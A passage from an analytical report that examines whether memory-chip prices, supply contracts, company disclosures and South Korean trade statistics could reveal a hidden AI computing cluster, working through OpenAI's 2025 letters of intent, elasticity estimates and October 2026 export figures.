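|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 4–5 times | 1.3–1.7 times |
| Q4 2025 | 2.7–3.4 times | 0.9–1.1 times |
| Q1 2026 | 1.4–1.7 times | 0.5–0.6 times |

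On this arithmetic, DDR5 and HBM were about equal at the end of 2025, and DDR5 was well ahead a quarter later. TrendForce reached the same date from die sizes, yields and prices. DRAMeXchange reports that 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules overtook HBM in both revenue per wafer and profitability in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce had predicted in October 2025 that this would happen.

HBM prices lagged because makers had committed much of their supply at low prices before the shortage arrived. According to TrendForce, Nvidia opened talks on its 2026 supply in May 2025, while buyers still had the stronger position, and obtained prices well below those of 2025.

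Some memory makers responded by moving capacity back to DDR5. That left less HBM for sale just as AI chip designers were raising their orders, and makers could renegotiate contracts they had priced too low. I-Connect007 reports that in December 2025 TrendForce expected HBM3E prices to rise slightly in 2026, though two months earlier it had forecast a fall. The shift in capacity can't have been large, because HBM's share of wafers kept growing. HBM prices also didn't rise much at first. In the analysts' forecasts that Jishnu and Ansari collected in January 2026, SK hynix's HBM price rose 1% over the year and its conventional DRAM price rose 78%.

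The larger adjustment came in the talks for 2027. Zafar explains in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* that memory makers have the advantage because, if a customer rejects their HBM price, they can use the wafers for DDR5 and earn more. IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* reports TrendForce's November forecast that HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, would rise from $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50 in 2027. Counterpoint had put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. At a trade ratio of three, HBM would have to sell for about $5.70 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer, which is slightly above the top of TrendForce's range.

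Even a rise in the price of HBM itself doesn't show that customers are buying more of it. TrendForce expected the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027, partly because newer and more expensive generations would make up more of the total. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* adds that AI chip designers were considering stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, to save money and spread scarce HBM over more chips. The smaller stacks would probably cost 10 to 20% more per gigabit, because each one needs the same base chip as a larger stack. A customer could therefore buy fewer bits at a higher unit price and still build more accelerators.

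An observer with only price data could not tell whether an undeclared buyer in late 2025 had wanted HBM for accelerators or DDR5 for ordinary servers, because prices would have risen in the same order in both cases. If the buyer had acquired a large number of accelerators, their HBM would have used wafers that could have made DDR5, so DDR5 prices would have risen first and HBM prices would have followed at the next yearly negotiation. If the buyer had wanted only DDR5, its price would still have risen first, and memory makers would have used that increase to demand more for HBM the following year.

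### OpenAI's letters of intent

OpenAI is the single buyer most likely to have visibly affected memory prices. On 1 October 2025 it announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for Stargate, its data center program, and the widely reported figure was 900,000 wafers a month. Because the date is exact and the quantity was very large, the case is a useful test of what can be learned from market data.

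The three companies described the figure of 900,000 wafers a month differently. SK Group (2025) said that SK hynix would prepare to meet OpenAI's demand for up to that many wafers of HBM, more than twice the whole industry's HBM capacity, and left actual volumes to later talks. Samsung (2025) said that OpenAI's demand for DRAM might reach that level and that Samsung would supply part of it. OpenAI (2025) called it a target for the two makers' output. In all three accounts the figure covered both suppliers, and none gave a date for reaching it. Burch reports that Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president, connected it with 2029.

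The companies also did not make clear what kind of memory the wafers would hold. SK's chairman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had asked for 900,000 wafers of HBM, according to SK Group's *SK Hosts SK AI Summit 2025* (2025), while Samsung's announcement referred to DRAM in general. The difference matters because HBM holds only about a third as many bits per wafer as DDR5.

The claim that this was 40% of world output comes from dividing 900,000 wafers a month by Clubic's figure for world capacity, 2.25 million. Other estimates of capacity are lower. Wccftech cites a forecast of 1.955 million for 2026, which would make the share 46%, and New Kerala, an Indian news site, reports about 1.5 million, which would make it 60%. All three percentages compare demand that might arrive years later with capacity in 2025 or 2026. The same demand would be a smaller share of output in 2029.

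The letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything. The Tribune's *Altman turns to Samsung, SK as AI expansion faces chip supply challenges*, citing the Korea Herald, describes the 900,000 figure as a production target, not a binding order, and The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* makes the same point. Clubic reports that neither maker knew the other was signing. They may have negotiated separately, but the heads of both groups and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met South Korea's president together before the announcement.

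Burch treats the letters as contracts and suggests that AI companies may be buying up memory to stop people running models on their own devices. She estimates that a 10-gigawatt Stargate would need about 3 million wafers, under 30% of a year's supply at 900,000 a month. But she assumes half a wafer for each of 3 million circuit boards, which comes to only 1.5 million wafers. A bigger problem is that she compares OpenAI's needs with wafers it had not agreed to buy. The 900,000 figure is a ceiling for some later year, so it is poor evidence of hoarding in 2026.

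By late 2026 neither side had reported any deliveries under the letters. The closest evidence is TrendForce News' *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026), which relays reports that Samsung supplies HBM4 for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own design, but gives no quantity. OpenAI also gets memory inside the Nvidia accelerators it uses, so it may have received a great deal of DRAM outside the letters.

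Altman visited Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea at the end of October 2026, and TechRadar reports that no one announced a new supply deal. Samsung had already sold all its HBM for 2027. SK hynix said that firm contracts and volumes under negotiation accounted for its production through 2029, according to The Tribune.

### Prices before and after the letters

Prices were already rising when OpenAI signed its letters of intent. Burch dates the first increases to September 2025, including a 30% increase at Micron. TrendForce first raised its modest fourth-quarter forecast four weeks after the signing, citing larger orders from cloud providers.

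Shop prices rose too. Clubic reports that a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit at the French retailer LDLC went from €139 to more than €340 within weeks, and argues that the market treated the letters as firm orders. That is plausible, because a cloud provider that believed OpenAI was about to take 40% of the world's DRAM had good reason to order early. But cloud providers had been building up stocks since the summer, which could also explain the timing of the price rise.

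OpenAI's retreat offers a second test, because if the letters raised prices, prices should have weakened once the letters looked doubtful. In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand their data center campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, as The Deep Dive reports. The Telegraph then claimed that OpenAI's cuts had lowered memory prices. PC Gamer's *Report claims OpenAI spending cuts have 'hit' memory prices* checked several memory kits and found little support for this. One had fallen from $410 to $370, while another had fluctuated between about $515 and $657 since February. The article also notes that lower orders would not affect shop prices that quickly.

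Clubic reports that DDR5 prices fell about 7% that March but attributes the fall to Google, which had just published a method for compressing the memory that AI models use while running. Contract prices then rose by roughly 60 to 80% in the second quarter. OpenAI had been the largest announced buyer, but its withdrawal had no visible effect on contract prices, so either the letters mattered little by then or other buyers had taken its place.

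There is no sign that the market had worked out the size of OpenAI's plans in advance. The talks were already public, since DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, had reported in July 2025 on a high-level visit in which SK hynix's chief executive took part, but the volume was new. After the announcement, shares in Samsung and SK hynix rose to their highest level in years, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. This suggests that the announcement surprised investors.

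This is weaker evidence about hidden buying than it first appears, because OpenAI had signed letters but had not yet taken the memory, so traders had no deliveries to notice. A hidden buyer would take deliveries without announcing them. The episode is better evidence that a public statement can plausibly move prices with no hardware behind it. More than a year later, outsiders still could not say how much of the 900,000 was real demand.

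### Three kinds of demand, one price

Memory makers' total orders (O) consist of memory for declared AI hardware (D), memory for hidden AI hardware (H), memory for everything else (N), and extra orders from buyers who fear a shortage (P).

O = D + H + N + P

The price responds to how far O exceeds what makers can supply, so an analyst who knows supply well might be able to estimate O from the price. To find H, the analyst would still have to subtract estimates of the other three, and the combined error in those estimates would have to be smaller than H.

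Even buyers can misjudge their own AI demand, although declared demand should be the easiest part to measure. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, filed a prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026. 이 reports in *HBM도 직접 조달"…증권신고서에 삼성·SK하이닉스 협상 거명* that its firm commitments for computing rose from about $105 billion at the end of 2025 to $587 billion six months later, and that it has signed about $245 billion more since. Anthropic also disclosed that it had badly underestimated its computing needs. The commitments are in dollars and cover chips, buildings and services, so converting them into gigabytes of memory would add another error.

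Buying driven by fear is even harder to measure because it depends on the price. A hidden purchase that raised prices a little could lead other companies to order early, and their orders would raise prices further. The total price rise would then be larger than the hidden purchase alone would have caused. A rumor could also start this process without any hidden purchase.

Panic orders eventually look different from real ones. When supply recovers, panicked buyers cancel orders and use up their stocks, while a company that has installed its memory has nothing to cancel. But TrendForce's main forecast is that contract prices won't start falling until early 2028, and a cluster bought in late 2025 could have been running for two years by then.

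## Would the memory bought for a hidden cluster move prices?

A hidden cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s would use less than a tenth of a percent of the world's yearly DRAM capacity, far too little to show up in prices. A cluster of more than a million might raise prices noticeably if its owner bought the memory within a year and the market was already short. Even then, there could be no effect if the chips came out of production that other customers would have bought. These conclusions rest on simple arithmetic from published figures and a few assumptions. No research firm appears to have published an estimate.

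### Memory in each server

Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100 chips and 2 terabytes of DDR5, or 250 gigabytes of DDR5 per chip. The server's main processors use this host memory to prepare data for the H100s. Each H100 also has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which takes as much wafer capacity to make as 240 gigabytes of DDR5. The host memory therefore uses about as much wafer capacity as the HBM, and together they use as much as 490 gigabytes of DDR5 would.

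A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 8 petabytes of HBM and 25 petabytes of DDR5 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Memory makers could have used the wafers for both to produce about 49 petabytes of DDR5 instead.

An owner can cut the host memory more easily than the HBM, which comes attached to the accelerator. In September 2026 a common DDR5 chip cost $3 per gigabit, so the 250 gigabytes of host memory behind one H100 would have cost about $6,000. The H100's HBM would have cost about $1,300 at TrendForce's 2026 price for HBM4. Halving the host memory would save about $3,000 per accelerator and reduce the wafers needed by a quarter.

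Newer accelerators can raise or lower this figure. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips, 76% more memory. Including the same host memory, it takes as much wafer as 670 gigabytes of DDR5. A more recent chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM and 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, roughly the specification of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, would need about 450 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, assuming 2 terabytes of host memory for every eight chips. That is close to the figure for the original H100. A chip with the same memory but five times the computing power of an H100 would need only about 220. If computing power grows faster than memory, each unit of hidden computing power will add less to memory demand.

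The price signal is even weaker if the cluster's accelerators use LPDDR as host memory, or GDDR in place of HBM, because some of the memory is then bought in the markets for phone and graphics memory.

### How large a hidden cluster might be

The arithmetic below uses four cluster sizes, including 16, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The smallest, 16, is the reporting threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. According to the same draft, sites with more than 10,000 tend to cover a lot of ground and have visible features such as electrical substations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, concludes that hiding 100,000 would be difficult but could not be ruled out with full confidence.

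The largest size, 1.5 million, comes from a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and move their chips into data centers that both sides can inspect. The supplement models a covert Chinese project to estimate how many chips China could keep back. It assumes that the project starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the project and American enforcement are competent.

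The group's 80% interval for the computing power acquired without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal. Applied to the scenario's world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. Readers of the model quote its median as 1.5 million, while the scenario assumes a covert project of about 500,000.

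The 1.5 million figure does not account for the chance that someone detects the project later. The group models that separately and estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project would develop AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of the group's interval, so it is better read as a pessimistic case. It also differs from the 1.5 million chips, since 1.5% of the 2029 stock would be 3 million.

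Two estimates based on chips already made are similar in size. *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them and predicts that investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Those chips probably went to many buyers, so the estimate is a guide to how much hardware can move secretly but is of little use for judging the size of any one cluster.

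Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide separate clusters of 5,000 chips, each drawing about 6 megawatts, and train models across them. A project with 1.5 million H100s could occupy 300 such sites. Splitting it up would make it harder to find from its power use but wouldn't reduce the memory it needs. A market signal, if there were one, would therefore help detect the kind of project that satellites are most likely to miss.

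### The share of world output

Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough estimate of world DRAM output. Revenue of nearly $200 billion at an average price of $1.90 per gigabit implies that makers shipped about 105 billion gigabits, or 13 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). At that rate, they would ship about 53 exabytes a year. TrendForce's slightly lower revenue figure would make the estimate 4% lower.

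TrendForce expected HBM to reach 9% of the large makers' bits by the end of 2026, which would be about 4.7 exabytes a year. At the three-to-one trade ratio, total capacity equals about 62 exabytes of DDR5 a year. The table shows each cluster's memory needs as a share of these totals, based on the H100 server described above.

| H100s | HBM | Host DDR5 | Both, as DDR5 | Share of a year's DRAM capacity | Share of a year's HBM |
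|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3 TB | 4 TB | 7.8 TB | 0.00001% | 0.00003% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 PB | 2.5 PB | 4.9 PB | 0.008% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 8 PB | 25 PB | 49 PB | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| 1.5 million | 120 PB | 375 PB | 735 PB | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The 16-chip cluster uses as much wafer area as the memory of about 490 PCs with 16 gigabytes each, and a single school could buy more PCs than that. A purchase of 1.5 million H100s is very large for the chip market. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the company had sold about 4 million chips of the H100's generation, excluding China, through October 2025. But the memory in 1.5 million H100s takes up only about 1% of the memory market's capacity for one year.

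### From share to price

How far an extra purchase raises the price depends on how much other buyers and the makers adjust. Economists describe this with elasticities. If the demand elasticity is 0.2, a 10% price rise leads buyers to purchase 2% less. If the supply elasticity is 0.1, the same rise leads makers to ship 1% more. When a new buyer takes a share of output, the price has to rise until the other buyers' cuts and the makers' extra shipments free up that share:

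price rise ≈ share of output bought ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With the two elasticities above, a buyer who takes 1% of output raises the price by 1% ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3%.

The 2025–2026 surge gives rough bounds on the elasticities. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20% while contract prices rose 5.3-fold to 7.3-fold. A constant demand elasticity of 0.11 to 0.13 would explain that fall in shipments. The true value could be higher if companies also put less memory in each device, or lower if shipments fell for other reasons too. Cloud providers probably responded less, since they placed extra orders as prices rose, though some switched to smaller modules.

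Supply responded little as well. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments grew by about 4% while prices rose by between 15% and 40%, which implies a supply elasticity of 0.1 to 0.3. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as makers moved to better manufacturing processes, and over the whole year shipments changed little despite a much larger price rise.

These figures suggest a sum of about 0.1 to 0.3 in a shortage. In a calm market the sum should be higher, because makers can meet an unusual order from stock, as they could in July 2025 when they held nine and a half weeks of supply. The table uses 1 for a calm market, which is a guess. It also assumes that makers can move wafers freely between HBM and DDR5, so the whole purchase affects one price.

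| H100s | Over a year, shortage | Over a year, calm market | In one quarter, shortage | In one quarter, calm market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.03–0.08% | 0.008% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.3–0.8% | 0.08% | 1–3% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 million | 4–12% | 1.2% | 16–47% | 5% |

Buying the memory in one quarter instead of over a year has four times the effect, because the same purchase is a four times larger share of what makers ship in that time. The formula works best for small changes and understates the largest ones. Using H200s would raise the figures by about 37%, because each chip needs more HBM.

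For a cluster of 1.5 million chips, a year is a more realistic buying period than three months. It matches the head start in the AI Futures model, and few sellers could deliver that many chips in three months without attracting attention. If the project started three years early and spread out its purchases, the yearly effect would fall to a third, at most 4%.

### The size that would stand out

TrendForce's first forecasts for the four quarters of the surge were too low by about 23% on average. After correcting for this consistent bias, the average error was about 9%. A hidden purchase would have to raise prices by at least that much before an analyst might be able to distinguish it from ordinary forecast error. The table gives the number of H100s whose memory would raise prices that much.

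| Price series and error to exceed | Over a year, shortage | Over a year, calm market | In one quarter, shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DRAM, 9% | 1.1–3.4 million | 11 million | 0.3–0.9 million |
| All DRAM, 23% | 2.9–8.7 million | 29 million | 0.7–2.2 million |
| HBM alone, 29% | 1.7–5.2 million | 17 million | – |

If its owner buys over a year, the 1.5 million cluster would raise prices by more than the typical forecast error only in the most favourable case, with the smaller error and the lowest elasticity. A price rise equal to the typical error would still be weak evidence, because errors of that size are common. Forecast errors would presumably be smaller in a calm market than they were during the surge, but they would have to be below about 1% for the same cluster to stand out.

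A cluster takes about twice as large a share of HBM alone, but HBM prices are also harder to forecast. TrendForce forecasts that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. That range is 29% either side of its midpoint, and the table uses that 29% as the forecast error. Yearly HBM contracts could also delay any effect on prices until the next negotiation. By then makers would have had time to move wafers from DDR5 to HBM, which would soften the effect. The HBM row uses the same elasticities as the other rows, for lack of better ones.

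Comparing prices with forecasts would also miss a hidden buyer that ordered through an ordinary-looking company. Memory makers would include the order in what they tell TrendForce, so its forecast would rise along with the price and an analyst would see no gap between them.

A hidden order could also raise prices by more than the formula gives if it set off panic buying.

### Chips that someone else would have bought

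A hidden buyer of diverted accelerators may not add to total memory demand, although the estimates so far assume it does. Suppose a front company obtains 100,000 H100s that Nvidia would otherwise have sold to a cloud provider. If Nvidia is already selling all it can make, it orders the same amount of HBM as before. The cloud provider buys less DDR5 because it doesn't need host memory for those chips. This drop in declared demand offsets the hidden demand, so the price doesn't change.

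The covert project in the AI Futures model depends on diversion, as did the smuggling that Epoch AI studied, so for both, the effects in the tables are closer to upper limits than to best guesses.

A buyer can also take chips from stock. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 H200s were in inventory at the start of 2026. The memory makers had already shipped the HBM in those chips, roughly 100 petabytes. Secretly buying the chips that spring would have created no new HBM orders unless Nvidia rebuilt its inventory afterwards.

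Diversion could still raise memory prices somewhat. The cloud provider in the example might keep the DDR5 it had already ordered, as American providers did in the second quarter of 2026 when they lacked processors. The market would then have to supply host memory for the hidden cluster as well. For 1.5 million H100s, that memory would total 375 petabytes, or about 0.6% of a year's capacity. In a shortage, that is enough to raise prices by 2 to 6%.

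The memory for a hidden cluster would add fully to HBM demand in two cases. In the first, a state would design its own accelerators and buy HBM for them, competing with Nvidia for the same stacks. In the second, Nvidia would have spare capacity, so it would make extra chips for the front company and order more HBM for them.

### The market after an agreement

If an agreement to limit AI sharply reduced lawful purchases of accelerators, HBM output would probably fall too, and a hidden cluster would take a larger share of it. If output fell to about 0.5 exabytes a year, a tenth of the 2026 level, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 1.7% of the year's HBM, and one of 1.5 million would take a quarter.

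The smaller, 100,000-chip cluster might still barely move the price. Makers would have idle production lines and would readily fill the order, so the supply elasticity would be high. If the supply and demand elasticities summed to 1, the cluster would raise the price by 1.7%, at a time when prices were already falling steeply as AI demand disappeared.

That matters because smaller clusters are more dangerous under a strict halt. In an online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, where declared computing power keeps growing. The same covert project might gain much more if governments had dismantled the chip supply chain and everyone else had stopped. An order for 8 petabytes of HBM would then be easier to notice in a manufacturer's order book than in memory prices.

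## What do contracts, allocations and trade statistics show that prices do not?

A price combines every buyer's purchases into one number. Memory makers, buyers and customs offices keep records of quantities, and some of those records name the buyer. In principle, these records could reveal a hidden purchase too small to move the price. But companies keep the records that name buyers private, and most of the figures that companies and governments publish are totals.

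| Record | Who holds it | When it appears | Detail | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation lists | Each memory maker | Before delivery, unpublished | Quantity of each product per customer | The final user |
| Long-term agreements | Maker and customer | At signing; the public gets totals later | Buyer, yearly volume, term, price limits | Purchases outside the agreement, the final user |
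| Prepayments | Maker, customer, their banks | Company accounts | One total in dollars | Customers and quantities |
| Statements that HBM is sold out | Makers publish them | Months or years ahead | One maker's output for a year | Buyers and volumes |
| Customer-concentration notes | Makers publish them | Annual accounts | Customers above 10% of revenue | Usually names, and all smaller customers |
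| Purchase commitments | Accelerator designers publish them | Quarterly accounts | One total in dollars | Memory's share |
| Korean trade statistics | Customs service and trade ministry publish them | Days to two weeks after the period | Value by product and destination | Companies, HBM as a separate item, the final user |

### Allocations and long-term agreements

A maker's allocation list is the most detailed of these records and exists before the memory ships, but outsiders see only summaries. A TrendForce survey from March 2026, reprinted by I-Connect007, mentions PC companies' fulfilment rates (the share of a request that the maker agrees to supply) but does not give any company's rate. An investigator looking for a hidden buyer would also want to see the requests, because a company that asks for 500,000 memory modules and gets 100,000 has an allocation like that of a much smaller customer.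 However, nervous buyers exaggerate their requests.

Long-term agreements show commitments further into the future. The best documented are the sixteen that Micron had signed by June 2026 (Micron, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that they guarantee Micron at least $100 billion in revenue and customers have backed them with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. Most of the large agreements last five years, according to International Business Times Australia's *Micron Warns Customers Who Skip Long-Term Chip Contracts Risk Losing Future Memory*. These take-or-pay contracts fix a volume for each year, and the two sides negotiate a price between a floor and a ceiling each quarter.

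An inspector who could read such a contract would learn the buyer's name, the quantity and the term. That amounts to a forecast of the buyer's hardware, which the inspector could compare with the buyer's declarations. The volumes should also be less inflated than those in ordinary orders, because customers have to pay for any excess they order. But Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot warns in CNA's *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle* that customers could renegotiate or abandon the contracts if demand weakens.

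An outsider can learn much less from the published totals than from the contracts. If the whole $100 billion were for DRAM, it would buy 12.5 exabytes over the life of the agreements at a floor price of $1 per gigabit, and half that at $2. Without the floor prices, an outsider cannot convert the total into a quantity, let alone divide it among sixteen customers.

Supply agreements also make it harder to buy memory discreetly. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said that customers without one "may not be able to get much allocation" in the next shortage. Micron's customers have put up about 22% of their minimum payments in advance. The host memory for a cluster of 1.5 million H100s would cost about $9 billion at September 2026 prices. On Micron's terms, the cluster's owner would have to put up roughly $2 billion in advance, and a bank would have a record of the payment or guarantee.

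### How price limits weaken the price signal

By December 2026, price ceilings applied to nearly half of the DRAM that customers bought, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). The article reports that TrendForce expected some makers' selling prices for server DRAM to rise more slowly than the market average in the fourth quarter, because prices under a ceiling cannot follow the market upwards.

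If price rises are capped at 5% a quarter for half the market's memory, and that half rises by the full 5% while the other half rises by 20%, the average rise is 12.5%, the midpoint of TrendForce's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026. The average would be the same if the capped half did not rise at all and the rest rose by 25%. The same published average can therefore reflect quite different degrees of scarcity. Prices under agreements can also keep rising towards their ceilings after demand has levelled off.

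A newcomer without an agreement would still push up the price in the uncapped half of the market. If it bought 1% of world output, that would be 2% of the uncapped half. With supply and demand elasticities that sum to 0.3, the uncapped price would rise by about 6.7%, twice the 3.3% rise in a market without agreements. The average rise across both halves would still be 3.3%. The uncapped price is therefore the more sensitive signal of new buying, but published averages don't separate it from the capped price.

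A buyer with an agreement would be harder to notice. A cloud provider could sign for more memory than it needed and pass the surplus to a hidden cluster. The provider would pay the capped price, and any effect would appear in the prices other customers paid.

### What companies disclose

Statements that HBM is sold out are useful mainly for timing. After Micron announced in December 2025 that its 2026 HBM was sold out, anyone who wanted it probably had to get it through an existing customer. Micron did not name the customers or give the number of gigabytes in the announcement, and a seller has an interest in telling investors that its product is scarce. Analysts who need quantities can buy estimates, such as the HBM package from TrendForce's *DRAMeXchange 시장 정보 서비스*, which costs $25,000 a year and includes quarterly figures for makers' market shares, average price, wafer capacity and demand.

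Accounting rules in the United States and South Korea require companies to disclose customers that bring in 10% or more of revenue, but generally not to name them. The threshold is too high to expose a hidden cluster. Micron's revenue was $41.46 billion in the three months to 28 May 2026, so at that rate a customer would have to spend about $16.6 billion a year to reach 10%. All the memory for 1.5 million H100s, including the HBM, would cost about $11 billion, so a buyer could get all of it from Micron within a year without triggering disclosure. According to Medici List, an automatically generated company profile and therefore a weak source, Micron's ten largest customers have historically accounted for about half of its revenue.

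Accounts also report prepayments, again as a total. Micron filed its accounts five weeks after its fiscal year ended on 28 August 2025. According to edgar.tools' *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities* (2025), the accounts show that $778 million of that year's revenue came from shipments against prepayments and similar obligations outstanding when the year began. Compared with that figure, the $18 billion in deposits by June 2026 shows that customers had started paying far more in advance. The totals don't identify the customers, although CNA reports that Micron named Nvidia as one of those behind its agreements.

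Accelerator designers report the buyers' side of these deals. Nvidia's quarterly accounts include its total purchase commitments to suppliers, which cover chip manufacturing and packaging as well as memory. A jump in the total suggests that Nvidia expects to sell more accelerators, but it doesn't show who will buy them.

### How Korea's trade figures work

South Korea, home to the two largest memory makers, publishes trade data much sooner than companies publish accounts. The Korea Customs Service releases running totals for the first 10 and first 20 days of each month. On 23 November, WAM, the Emirati state news agency, reported chip exports of $38.5 billion for the first 20 days of the month in *Korea’s exports more than double in first 20 days of November* (2026). The full-month figure, $62.98 billion, came out on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports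 double to record on chip boom* (2026). About two weeks after each month ends, the government adds a breakdown by product and destination.

Export totals for the first 20 days of a month can be misleading. In November, that period contained 16 of the month's 23 working days. Scaling up the 20-day figure by working days gives $55.3 billion for the full month, which is 12% too low because exporters shipped more per day at the end of the month.

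Customs declarations classify memory chips under the international code 8542.32, which Korea divides further. Treayo's *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 85423230 (Multichip integrated circuits)?*, a page on a tariff lookup site, lists 8542.32.30 as the code for packages of several memory chips, which customs measures in units and kilograms. Analysts use exports of these packages as a proxy for HBM because an HBM stack contains several chips. But the code also covers other products, such as the combined memory packages in phones, and it doesn't distinguish capacity, so a 24-gigabyte stack and a 36-gigabyte stack each count as one unit.

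Aicel, a Korean data company, breaks these exports down by the location of the makers' factories. *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025* (Chiang and Strom, 2025) reports Aicel's figure of $1.29 billion for exports from SK hynix's main sites that month, 30% less than in December. Exports from Samsung's sites fell by 62%, and exports to Taiwan from all makers fell by 51%. Some analysts blamed seasonal demand. January also had fewer working days, and adjusting for them reduces SK hynix's fall to 19%. Because these exports can halve in a month for ordinary reasons, they are a poor signal of a single large purchase.

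Taiwan is the usual destination to watch because TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, joins HBM to Nvidia's processors there. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Korean memory exports to Taiwan rose 226% in the first half of 2024, while total memory exports rose 89%. Market watchers attributed the difference to SK hynix's HBM. Taiwan's share of Korean chip exports rose from 6.4% in 2020 to 14.5% in 2024, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea’s chip exports to China slow amid surge in Taiwan shipments*.

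SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook Sample* (2025) treats Taiwan's memory imports from Korea, which had risen 92% in a year, as an indicator of HBM use at TSMC. Korea separately records the same shipments as exports, so an analyst can check one country's figures against the other's.

### October 2026, worked through

The table gives Korean exports in billions of dollars for three months of 2026. The figures come from *8월 ICT 수출 163% 급증한 600억달러 '사상최대'…하반기도 '순풍'* (최, 2026), OhmyNews' *ICT 수출 역대 최대... 반도체만 603억 달러* and 김's *10월 ICT 수출 202% 폭증한 703억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 80% 차지*. The wider category, information and communication technology (ICT), includes chips, computers, storage drives and phones.

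| Exports, $bn | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 46.7 | 60.3 | 56.5 |
| Chips to China and Hong Kong | 24.4 | – | 24.5 |
| Chips to the United States | 4.3 | – | 10.3 |
| Chips to Taiwan | 5.2 | – | 7.3 |
| All ICT goods to Taiwan | 5.5 | 9.1 | 7.6 |

Korea sent $7.3 billion of chips to Taiwan in October. If they had all been HBM at TrendForce's 2026 price for HBM4, $2.05 per gigabit, they would have held about 446 petabytes. That is more than the world's monthly HBM output, which was about 390 petabytes based on a rough estimate of 4.7 exabytes a year. Some of that output came from Micron, which does not make its HBM in Korea. So some of the chips must have been something other than HBM, unless the price or output estimate is well off. The $7.3 billion also includes processors and other logic chips.

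The year-on-year change is just as hard to interpret. Chip exports to Taiwan rose by 79% from October 2025. If they were all HBM and its price stayed the same, HBM shipments also rose by 79%. But the contract price of a common DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold over almost the same period. If DDR5 made up 18% of the export value in October 2025, its higher price alone would explain the whole increase, even if HBM shipments did not grow. That share is plausible, since the Asia Business Daily's *Despite Fewer Working Days, Exports Rise for Nine Consecutive Months* lists DDR5 alongside HBM among the memory that Korea was then sending to Taiwan.

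Taiwan's share of Korean chip exports fell from about 26% to 13% over the same year because the memory that Korea sold elsewhere became much more expensive, while yearly contracts held down the price of HBM. An analyst who used that share to measure AI demand would have wrongly concluded that AI was becoming less important during a boom.

Monthly changes in exports to Taiwan can be larger than the purchase an analyst would be looking for. The HBM in 100,000 H100s would be worth about $130 million, or 2% of October's chip exports to Taiwan. At the same price, the HBM in 1.5 million H100s would be worth about $2 billion. ICT exports to Taiwan rose by $3.5 billion between August and September, then fell by $1.4 billion in October.

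Korean chip exports to the United States more than doubled in two months, while the contract price of a common 8-gigabit DRAM chip rose only 15% between July and October. Most of the increase must therefore have come from larger quantities, more expensive products or a change in shipping route. The most likely cause is the extra server modules that American cloud providers ordered after signing long-term agreements. But the increase was about $6 billion a month, and two months of it would buy all the memory for a cluster of 1.5 million H100s. The statistics don't name the importers, so the increase could reflect either those orders or such a cluster.

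### Value, weight and destination

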